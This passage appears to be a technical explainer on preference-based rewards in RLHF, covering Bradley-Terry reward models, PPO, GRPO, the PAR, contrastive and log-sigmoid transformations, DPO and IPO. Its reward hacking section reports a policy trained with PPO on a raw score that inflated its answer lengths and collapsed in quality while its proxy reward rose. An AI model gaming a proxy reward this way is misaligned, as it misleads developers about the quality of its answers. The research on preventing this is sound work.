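# Preferences as the reward signal in training language models

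## What is a preference-based reward, and what does it replace?

A preference-based reward is a number given to each answer a language model writes during reinforcement learning, which makes answers with high rewards more likely. The number is the estimated chance that a judge would prefer the answer to another answer to the same prompt, or the share of such comparisons that the answer wins. It replaces the absolute score that most developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant people find useful.

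RLHF starts with a model trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first fine-tune this model on example answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons between the model's answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to scores

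Many prompts, such as a request for a poem or a tactful email, have no single right answer, and writing good examples is slow and expensive. Judging answers is easier than writing them. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert observes that people can pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves. Developers sometimes collect ratings of single answers, but nearly all train on pairs in which one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels can come from people or from another AI model.

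*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shows how this works in practice. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. The dataset for the reward model had about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data itself contained a good deal of disagreement.

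The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for a small one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Nobody tells the model what this number should be, because the labelers only ever said which answer was better. To get from one to the other, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it in this form:

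$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential gives the version on the right, where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95.

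Training then adjusts the reward model so that the labelers' actual choices become as likely as possible under this formula. For one pair, with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, the next update pushes the two scores towards the right order.

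Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant c to each score changes nothing, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Lambert makes this point about one constant added to every score in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. Because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts. It could be 5 for one prompt and −20 for the next, and the loss would not change. The absolute level of a score therefore has no meaning, and a recipe that scores 4 is not necessarily a better answer than a proof that scores 1. The comparisons do determine the gap between two answers to one prompt, where a lead of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring answer. OpenAI set the free constant by convention, shifting InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' own example answers scored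 zero on average.

### Training the policy on the score

In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update changes the policy's probabilities. The raw score serves here as a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want and that nobody can measure directly. The policy does not chase the score alone, since the objective includes a cost for moving away from the starting model, usually the model that came out of fine-tuning on examples:

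$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The second term, the KL penalty, is the coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero when they give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. In practice the penalty is applied at each token, while the score is added only at the end of the answer. A token that the policy makes twice as probable as the starting model did adds 0.69β to the penalty.

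Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change which policy is best under this objective, because every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount. The constant can still affect training, depending on the algorithm's criterion for a good answer.

InstructGPT was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will receive. The actual reward minus this prediction is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. A score of 3 makes an answer's tokens more likely if the critic predicted 2, and less likely if it predicted 5. The critic therefore has to learn the arbitrary level of the scores for every prompt, and the advantages are inaccurate until it does. PPO also limits each update by clipping. With the usual setting of 0.2, the policy gains nothing more from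 raising a good token's probability once it is 20% above its value in the previous round.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no critic. That saves a lot of memory, since the critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt instead, and each answer's advantage comes from its peers:

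$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean score is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 100 to all four scores or multiplying them all by ten would not change the advantages. GRPO's advantages are therefore always relative, but its reward need not be preference-based. In many training runs, the r in the formula is a raw score.

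### Reward hacking

The last stage trains the policy to increase r, which only approximates what people want. Lambert's lecture lists what the reward model has to reduce to one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the labeler's culture and the interface the labeler used. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the resulting problems with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Early in training, higher-scoring answers tend to be better. Later, the policy drifts towards kinds of answers that were rare in the comparison data, where the score depends on surface features that used to accompany quality, such as length or an authoritative tone.

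Reward hacking here means raising the proxy reward while true quality stays flat or falls. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a less demanding formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of the policies under consideration in opposite orders, even if no one trains either policy. When the set of possible policies is rich enough, a proxy that is not constant can avoid hacking in this sense only by ranking all policies exactly as the true reward does. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a preference-based reward to make hacking impossible. A more useful way to compare it with a raw score is by how soon hacking sets in during actual training and how much damage it does.

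The damage can be very large. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on the reward model's raw score. The proxy reward kept rising. After one pass through the training data, the average length of the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday instructions, had risen from 899 to 2,008. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, compared these answers with the starting model's and preferred the new ones in 0.37% of cases, or 0.1% after a correction for length. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, which grades answers out of ten, the model's score fell from 4.56 to 1.93. Bias in the AI judge might have explained a result of 45% against 55%, but a drop to almost nothing on one benchmark, with a matching drop on another, is hard to explain that way.

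### The three forms

Researchers have put comparisons into the reward in three main ways. The one that takes the least work leaves the reward model unchanged. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference As Reward (PAR). The reward model scores both the new answer and a reference answer, usually one from the starting model, and the policy's reward is the sigmoid of the difference. If the new answer scores 2.0 and the reference answer 0.5, the reward is σ(1.5), or 0.82. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeler would prefer the new answer.

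Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, replace the single-answer score with a comparison judge, a language model trained to read two answers together and output yes or no to whether one is better. The judge compares each new answer with a reference answer, a known good answer from the dataset, which is harder to beat than one from an earlier version of the policy. Judges of this sort tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so Xu and colleagues ask the question in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives the new answer a 0.8 chance of being better in one order and 0.7 in the other, the reward is 0.75. An answer identical to the reference answer gets exactly 0.5.

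The remaining approach needs no reference answer, because the policy's answers serve as opponents for each other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, developed it for models that generate images. For each prompt the model produces a group of G images, a judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of other images that image } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

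*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) applied the same rule to a language model that writes long research answers, as a baseline for its own method. The model writes eight answers per prompt, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. Each answer is compared with the seven others, so its win rate can only be a multiple of 1/7, from 0 to 1.

| Form | Comparison | Judge | Number that reaches the policy |
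|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of a score difference (PAR, Fu and colleagues) | The new answer's score with a reference answer's score | An ordinary reward model, which reads each answer on its own | Sigmoid of the difference, between 0 and 1 |
| Comparison judge with a reference answer (Pairwise-RL, Xu and colleagues) | The new answer with a reference answer, side by side | A model that reads both together | Estimated chance that the new answer is better, averaged over both orders |
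| Win rate within a group (Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues) | Each answer with every other answer to the same prompt | A model that reads two answers at a time | Share of comparisons won, from 0 to 1 |

PAR still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption because it computes its probabilities from scores. A judge that compares two answers directly does not need that assumption, and its verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

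### What changes for the policy, and how DPO differs

In each form, the policy still receives one number per answer rather than learning from the comparison itself, as the name might suggest, so the rest of the machinery can stay in place. Xu and colleagues use the KL-penalised objective from above but replace r with the chance of winning. Pref-GRPO puts the win rates directly into the GRPO formula for the advantage.

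A preference-based reward is on a different scale, though. A raw score has no upper limit, so an answer that leads the reference answer by 10 earns five points more than one that leads by 5. After the sigmoid, the two rewards are 0.99995 and 0.993, which are practically the same. The reward also depends on other answers. An answer with a score of 2.0 earns 0.82 against a reference answer at 0.5 but only 0.27 against one at 3.0. When the reward is a win rate, the opponents change at every step and improve as the policy does. If every pair has exactly one winner, the average win rate in a group is one half throughout training, so a flat reward curve doesn't mean that learning has stopped. Yang and colleagues measured progress on a separate benchmark because their tournament rewards show only how an answer did against the others in its group.

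Readers who know the field may also think of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023 that learns from comparisons too. It works differently. Liu and colleagues derive it from the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, raises those of answers with high rewards, and divides by Z(x) so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

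$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the awkward one, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt. It is a constant of just the kind that drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so it cancels when the formula compares two answers. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the policy and the starting model:

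$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO fits the policy directly to a stored set of chosen and rejected answers. Standard DPO generates no new answers during training and uses no separate model to compute rewards. With a preference-based reward, the policy keeps generating answers that no labeler has seen, so a reward model or a comparison judge has to score each one.

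## How is a score turned into a preference?

PAR, from Fu and colleagues, changes one step in an ordinary PPO run by converting the reward model's score into a predicted preference before PPO uses it. The policy still writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the critic predicts the reward.

### The algorithm

For each prompt, the calculation has five steps:

1. The policy writes an answer.
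2. The starting model writes M reference answers to the same prompt. The default is M = 10.
3. The reward model scores all M + 1 answers, which gives r for the new answer and r_ref¹ to r_refᴹ for the others.
4. The training code subtracts each reference score from r, applies the sigmoid to each difference, and averages the M results.
5. The average becomes the reward at the last token of the new answer. Every token, including the last, also carries its own KL penalty.

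Steps 3 and 4 amount to this formula:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

For an answer of T tokens, the reward at token t is then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t = T \\[2ex] -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

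Fu and colleagues list a default β of 0.005. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the policy makes each of them 10% more probable than the starting model does. The penalties add up to 0.005 × 200 × log 1.1, or about 0.10. If the preference part of the reward is 0.575, the total reward is about 0.48.

That value of 0.575 comes from a small example with M = 2. The new answer scores 2, and the two reference answers score 0 and 3. The differences are 2 and −1, their sigmoids are 0.881 and 0.269, and the average is 0.575. Averaging the reference scores first would give σ(2 − 1.5) = 0.622 instead. The value 0.575 is the new answer's average chance of beating the two answers that the starting model wrote, while 0.622 is its chance of beating an imaginary answer with a score of 1.5.

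The gap can be much wider if one reference answer scores very low. Say nine reference answers score 2, the tenth is gibberish that scores −18, and the new answer also scores 2. PAR's reward is 0.55, the average of nine ties at 0.5 and one certain win at 1. The mean reference score is 0, so centering on the mean would give σ(2), or 0.88, a high reward for an answer that only ties with nine of the ten references.

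With only one reference answer (M = 1), the reward depends on which answer the starting model happens to write. The new answer in the first example would get a reward of either 0.881 or 0.269. Averaging over ten reference answers removes most of this randomness, although Fu and colleagues found that one was enough in practice.

The pseudocode for PAR also contains a length penalty that the formula leaves out. If the new answer's length is over 300 (presumably in tokens), the code subtracts 0.01 from its score for every unit above 300 before applying the sigmoid. An answer of length 400 loses one point, so a lead of 2 over a reference answer earns 0.73 instead of 0.88. The code does not penalize the reference scores, so a word-for-word copy of a reference answer of length 400 would earn 0.27 rather than 0.5. The code applies the same penalty before the other transformations in the comparison,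 but in PAR it makes the reward for a long answer lower than the preference the reward model predicts.

### Why the result is a predicted preference

Each sigmoid in PAR's average applies the Bradley-Terry formula, which was used to train the reward model, to the new answer and one reference answer. Its value is therefore the preference the reward model predicts for that pair, written P_φ(y ≻ y_ref | x), where φ stands for the reward model. Fu and colleagues call this the hidden preference because an ordinary RLHF run never computes it, even though the reward model already contains everything needed to do so.

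The average over M reference answers also has a simple meaning. It estimates the chance that the new answer would beat a random answer from the starting model:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} \approx \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so each is equally likely to produce the better answer of a pair. Because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, the expected reward is exactly 0.5 for every prompt, ignoring the length penalty. An average of 0.7 later in the run means the reward model predicts that the policy would win 70% of comparisons with the starting model.

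The labelers might still disagree with the prediction. If the reward model scores a padded answer 4 points higher than an equally good reference answer, PAR's reward is 0.98, even though labelers would be split evenly between the two. The sigmoid limits the reward for such a mistake but doesn't correct it.

### How the incentive fades

The slope of the sigmoid shows how much a small rise in the score adds to the reward. At a score difference of d, the slope is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)).

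| Lead over the reference answer | Reward σ(d) | Slope | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When the raw score is used as the reward, each extra point raises the reward by the same amount. Under PAR, an extra point raises the reward more than a hundred times as much for an answer that ties with the reference answer as for one that already leads it by 6 points.

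The curve is symmetrical, so its slope at −4 is also 0.018. An answer that scores 4 points below the reference answer gets a reward of 0.018, and one that scores 3 points below gets 0.047, so PAR rewards the policy little for turning a terrible answer into a bad one. Using several reference answers reduces this problem if their scores vary, because a weak answer may still score close to the weakest of them.

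### A plain difference, and a logarithm

The idea of scoring an answer against the starting model's answers is older than PAR. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample up to five baseline answers per prompt before reinforcement learning begins. They score these once, store the results, and subtract the mean from each new score:

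$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = r - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{j}$$

In the example with reference scores of 0 and 3, an answer that scores 2 earns a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 20 earns 18.5. The subtraction removes the prompt's arbitrary constant without changing the best policy, but the reward still increases linearly with the score and has no upper limit.

Shen and colleagues made a further adjustment in practice. Their PPO code originally divided rewards by a running standard deviation, which kept growing during training and shrank the rewards, so they took that step out. The contrastive rewards were then so much smaller than the raw scores that the subtraction had much the same effect as a lower learning rate. To compensate, they multiplied the contrastive reward by

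$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of the raw reward}}{\text{running mean of the contrastive reward}}$$

This brings back some of the arbitrariness that the subtraction removed. If the two running means are 4 and 0.5, λ is 8. Adding 4 to every score from the reward model would not change its preferences, but it would double λ to 16. As written, the formula also gives a negative λ if raw scores average below zero while the policy beats its baselines, so better answers would receive lower rewards.

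Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a sigmoid as PAR does, but take its logarithm:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \log \sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation replaces an answer's score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. An answer counts as good if a labeler would prefer it to the reference answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of this as p(good) = σ(r − r_ref). The logarithm comes from the definition of the goal, which is a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by p(good)^(1/β). The best policy under the KL-penalised objective, as in the derivation of DPO, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), so the two match if the reward is log p(good).

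When both methods use the same single reference answer, the LSC reward is the logarithm of the PAR reward. It never exceeds 0 but has no lower limit. An answer that scores 4 points above the reference gets a reward of −0.02, one that scores 4 points below gets −4.02, and one that scores 10 points below gets −10.00. Far below the reference score, the LSC curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, and above the reference score it flattens much as PAR's does. The two methods therefore reward improvements to weak answers very differently. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.02 to the PAR reward and 0.69 to the LSC reward, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 0.02 and 0.04.

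For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues also set the reference score above that of a typical answer from the starting model, at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores that model's answers to a prompt would get. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the reference score is 3.07, and an answer that scores 2 earns a transformed reward of −1.37. Most answers early in training therefore score below the reference, where the transformation's slope is steep. For harmlessness, they instead used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference answers.

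The logarithm is also useful when developers want an answer to meet two standards at once. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one whose chances are 0.45 and 0.99. The raw score differences add up to 4.39 for both answers, so a sum of raw scores ranks them equally. If the two judgments are independent, the chance of meeting both standards is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the sum of two LSC rewards ranks the first answer higher. A sum of two PAR rewards would also rank it higher, by 1.80 to 1.44, but that sum is not the probability of meeting both standards.

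### Transformations without a reference answer

Fu and colleagues also compare PAR with three simpler transformations that use statistics collected during the run. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the raw scores, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores so far.

| Transformation | Reward | Range | Shape | Uses reference answers to the same prompt |
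|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Average of σ(r − r_ref) | 0 to 1 | S-curve, steepest at a tie | Yes |
| Contrastive reward (Shen and colleagues) | r − average r_ref | No limits | Straight line | Yes |
| LSC (Wang and colleagues) | log σ(r − r_ref), with r_ref at the 85th percentile | Below 0, no lower limit | Nearly straight below r_ref, flat far above it | Yes |
| Clipping | r, cut off at μ − s and μ + s | μ − s to μ + s | Straight line with flat ends | No |
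| Min-max scaling | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 0 to 1 | Straight line | No |
| Mean-deviation scaling | (r − μ) / s | No limits | Straight line | No |

Clipping and min-max scaling both bound the reward, but the reward for a given score can change as training produces new scores. If the running mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, clipping gives no extra reward for scores above 5. If the policy's scores then push the mean up to 6 and the standard deviation is still 2, that limit rises to 8. Under min-max scaling, an answer that sets a new record gets a reward of 1 and lowers the rewards for earlier scores. A score of 5 gets a reward of 1 when the scores so far run from −5 to 5, but 0.5 once the maximum has reached 15. PAR's scale stays fixed throughout training because its reference answers come from a model that does not change.

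None of these three transformations removes the constant that differs from prompt to prompt. With a linear reward, this mostly makes the critic's task harder, but Wang and colleagues point out that with a nonlinear reward, the constant also affects the difference between two answers' rewards. Suppose the reward is σ(r) with no reference score. On a prompt where two answers score 5 and 6, their rewards are 0.993 and 0.998. If the constant were 25 points lower, the same answers would score −20 and −19, and both rewards would be almost zero. In both cases the scores imply odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of the second answer, but the rewards are nearly equal. Subtracting the score of a reference answer as good as the weaker one would make the rewards 0.50 and 0.73 on both prompts.

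### What GRPO cancels

GRPO's normalisation makes several of these transformations pointless. Fu and colleagues give a short proof. Replace every reward r_i in a group with a·r_i + b, where a is positive. If the old mean and standard deviation were μ and s, the new ones are aμ + b and as, and the advantage becomes

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Min-max and mean-deviation scaling have this form, so they don't affect GRPO's advantages. The contrastive reward doesn't affect them either, because the mean reference score is the same for every answer to a prompt.

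Because a sigmoid is nonlinear, GRPO's normalization does not cancel its effect. In the earlier GRPO example, raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 gave advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. With one reference answer that scores 1, PAR turns the scores into 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.99, and the advantages become −1.50, −0.24, 0.57 and 1.18. The best answer now has a smaller advantage, and the answer that scored 3 goes from neutral to clearly positive.

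Dividing by the standard deviation, however, undoes much of the fading shown in the slope table. If all four scores rise by 6, to 7, 8, 9 and 12, and the reference answer stays at 1, the PAR rewards lie between 0.9975 and 1.0000. Under PPO, the choice between these answers would hardly matter, but GRPO divides the tiny differences by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.63, 0.02, 0.63 and 0.97. PAR still changes how the answers compare within the group, but it no longer makes the updates small once the policy scores far above the starting model.

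In online DPO, the policy generates two answers, the reward model marks the higher-scoring one as chosen, and the policy trains on the pair with the DPO loss. Reward shaping with an increasing function such as the sigmoid has no effect here, because it never changes which answer scores higher.

### The design principles

Fu and colleagues based PAR on general principles for reward shaping, two of which appear in every version of their argument. The reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then converge slowly. It should be bounded because very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, which makes the advantages unstable. Fast early growth is meant to help the policy learn quickly while its scores are still in the range where the reward model is fairly reliable, and slow convergence is meant to keep the policy from collapsing later.

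The sigmoid of a score difference is steepest at zero, which is the average difference when training begins. Individual differences can be far from zero, though. If the starting model's answers to a prompt have scores with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the scores of two answers has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so many comparisons are on the flatter parts of the curve from the first step.

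The principles differ between versions. The full paper has three, the third being that the reward should be a function of the centered score, meaning the score minus a reference score. In the abstract they presented at a workshop of ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Fu and colleagues left out the third principle and wrote that the reward should be "upper bounded", where the full paper has "bounded".

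This matters for the LSC transformation, which has an upper limit but no lower limit, so it meets the workshop version of the principle but not the stricter one. LSC did worse than PAR in the main experiment, but this doesn't show which wording is right, because the two methods also use different reference scores.

Many functions besides the sigmoid satisfy all three principles. Fu and colleagues also tried the hyperbolic tangent, a polynomial fitted to the sigmoid, and steeper sigmoids of the form

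$$\sigma_k(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kd}}, \qquad k = 2, 3$$

A steeper curve flattens sooner, but its output no longer equals the reward model's predicted preference. With k = 3, an answer that leads by one point gets a reward of 0.95, although the reward model predicts only a 0.73 chance that it wins. The hyperbolic tangent is the k = 2 curve stretched to run from −1 to 1, so the two would be equivalent under GRPO.

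Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their principles are imprecise. They fixed the upper bound at 1 without exploring other values, and they do not know how fast the reward should rise or level off. The bound matters only relative to the KL coefficient β, since doubling both the reward and β doubles the whole objective and does not change the best policy.

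## Does the change alter which model counts as best?

PAR ranks two answers in the same order as the raw score does, provided that both are compared with the same reference answers and the length penalty plays no part. Some uses of a reward model depend only on this order. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the rank of an answer's score among the model's answers determines how much more often this procedure returns that answer than the model alone would. Replacing every score with its sigmoid would not change which answer is kept, so it would not have helped in the paper's test on grade-school math problems, where the average score of the selected answers kept rising with N while their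 accuracy peaked and then fell.

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which depends on the size of each reward as well as their order. Suppose policy A always scores 1 point above the reference answer, while policy B scores 4 points above it on half the prompts and 1 point below it on the rest. B has the higher mean score, 1.5 to 1, but A has the higher mean preference, 0.731 to 0.625. Compared with A, B scores 3 points more on half the prompts, which raises the preference only from 0.731 to 0.982, and 2 points less on the rest, which lowers it from 0.731 to 0.269.

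### When the order of policies matters

A policy with no limits on its answers would give the best answer to every prompt, and the sigmoid doesn't change which answer that is. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove this more generally in *Preference learning made easy*. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, every strictly increasing function of the preference probability has the same best policy, and that policy has the highest possible win rate against any opponent. In the example, a policy that answers like B on B's good prompts and like A on the rest would beat both A and B, with a mean score of 2.5 and a mean preference of 0.857.

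In practice, training can't produce the best answer to every prompt, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move and one set of network weights has to serve all prompts. An update that improves some answers can therefore make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss, even though the overall loss fell. When a policy has to give up quality on some prompts to improve others, the shape of the reward determines which trade-offs are worthwhile.

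### A guarantee that PAR does not have

Reinforcement learning has an older and stricter idea of reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward are certain to leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is safe, and so is adding a bonus of this form at every step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

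Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The potential, Φ, is any function that gives each state a number. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 2 at the prompt, 5 halfway through the answer and 0 at the end. The two bonuses are the changes in potential, 3 and −5, which add up to −2. Another answer with a potential of 40 halfway through would get bonuses of 38 and −40, which also add up to −2. No policy can gain anything from the bonus, so the best policy stays the same.

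Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make an inferior policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses.

Without its rescaling, the contrastive reward of Shen and colleagues passes this test. Subtracting the mean reference score has the same effect as giving the prompt that score as its potential and every later state a potential of zero. PAR's sigmoid is a different kind of change because it replaces the original reward. Bahrpeyma's (2026) survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates additive shaping from reward replacement for this reason. PAR is therefore reward shaping only in the looser sense that it changes the reward before training.

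*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the 1999 result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. For an unrestricted policy that answers each prompt once, any increasing function of the score belongs to that set. Keeping the order of all policies, and not only the best one, is much harder. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two rewards rank every pair of models in the same order if and only if

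$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The constant b may differ between prompts, but the multiplier a must be the same for all of them. A sigmoid can't be written this way except on contrived sets of scores, so it must reverse the ranking of some pairs of models, as it did for A and B.

### One objective with different settings

The raw score and the predicted preference can both be seen as versions of one objective. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call it Ψ-preference optimization, or ΨPO:

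$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here p is the true probability that a labeler prefers y to y′, μ is the fixed distribution that y′ is drawn from, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function.

If Ψ is the log-odds function, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ inverts the sigmoid and returns the score difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Averaging over opponents leaves r(x, y) minus a constant, so the best policy is the one that ordinary RLHF aims for. If Ψ is the identity, the policy maximizes the preference itself. When the opponents come from the starting model, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives this reward as the expected preference over that model's answers. PAR uses the same reward but replaces the true preference with the reward model's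 prediction. If Ψ is the logarithm, the result is the log-sigmoid reward.

The three functions put very different values on the same improvement:

| Ψ | Reward it corresponds to | Preference rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | From 0.50 to 0.60 | From 0.98 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Raw score | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Identity | PAR | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Logarithm | Log-sigmoid | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

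Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds function because of the last column. Raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, although labelers would barely notice the first change.

They also argue that near-certain preferences weaken the KL penalty. If labelers always prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite gap between the two scores. The best policy then never produces y′, no matter how large β is. Small samples make such cases common. If the true preference is 0.8 and three labelers compare the answers, there is a 51% chance that all three choose the better one, which makes the observed preference 1.

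The identity function avoids this because its values stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, y and y′, y always beats y′, and the opponent is equally likely to be either. If an answer compared with itself counts as a tie, y has an expected preference of 0.75 and y′ has 0.25. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best policy for this objective, which has the same form as the one behind DPO, with the expected preference as the reward. If the starting model produces the two answers equally often, the best policy chooses y 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 0.1, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

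Azar and colleagues turned the identity case into a training method called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which learns from stored pairs as DPO does. For each answer in a pair, IPO takes the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the starting model. It then pulls the difference between the two answers' values towards 1/(2β). DPO has no such target, because its loss keeps falling as this difference grows.

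### How much of this carries over to PAR
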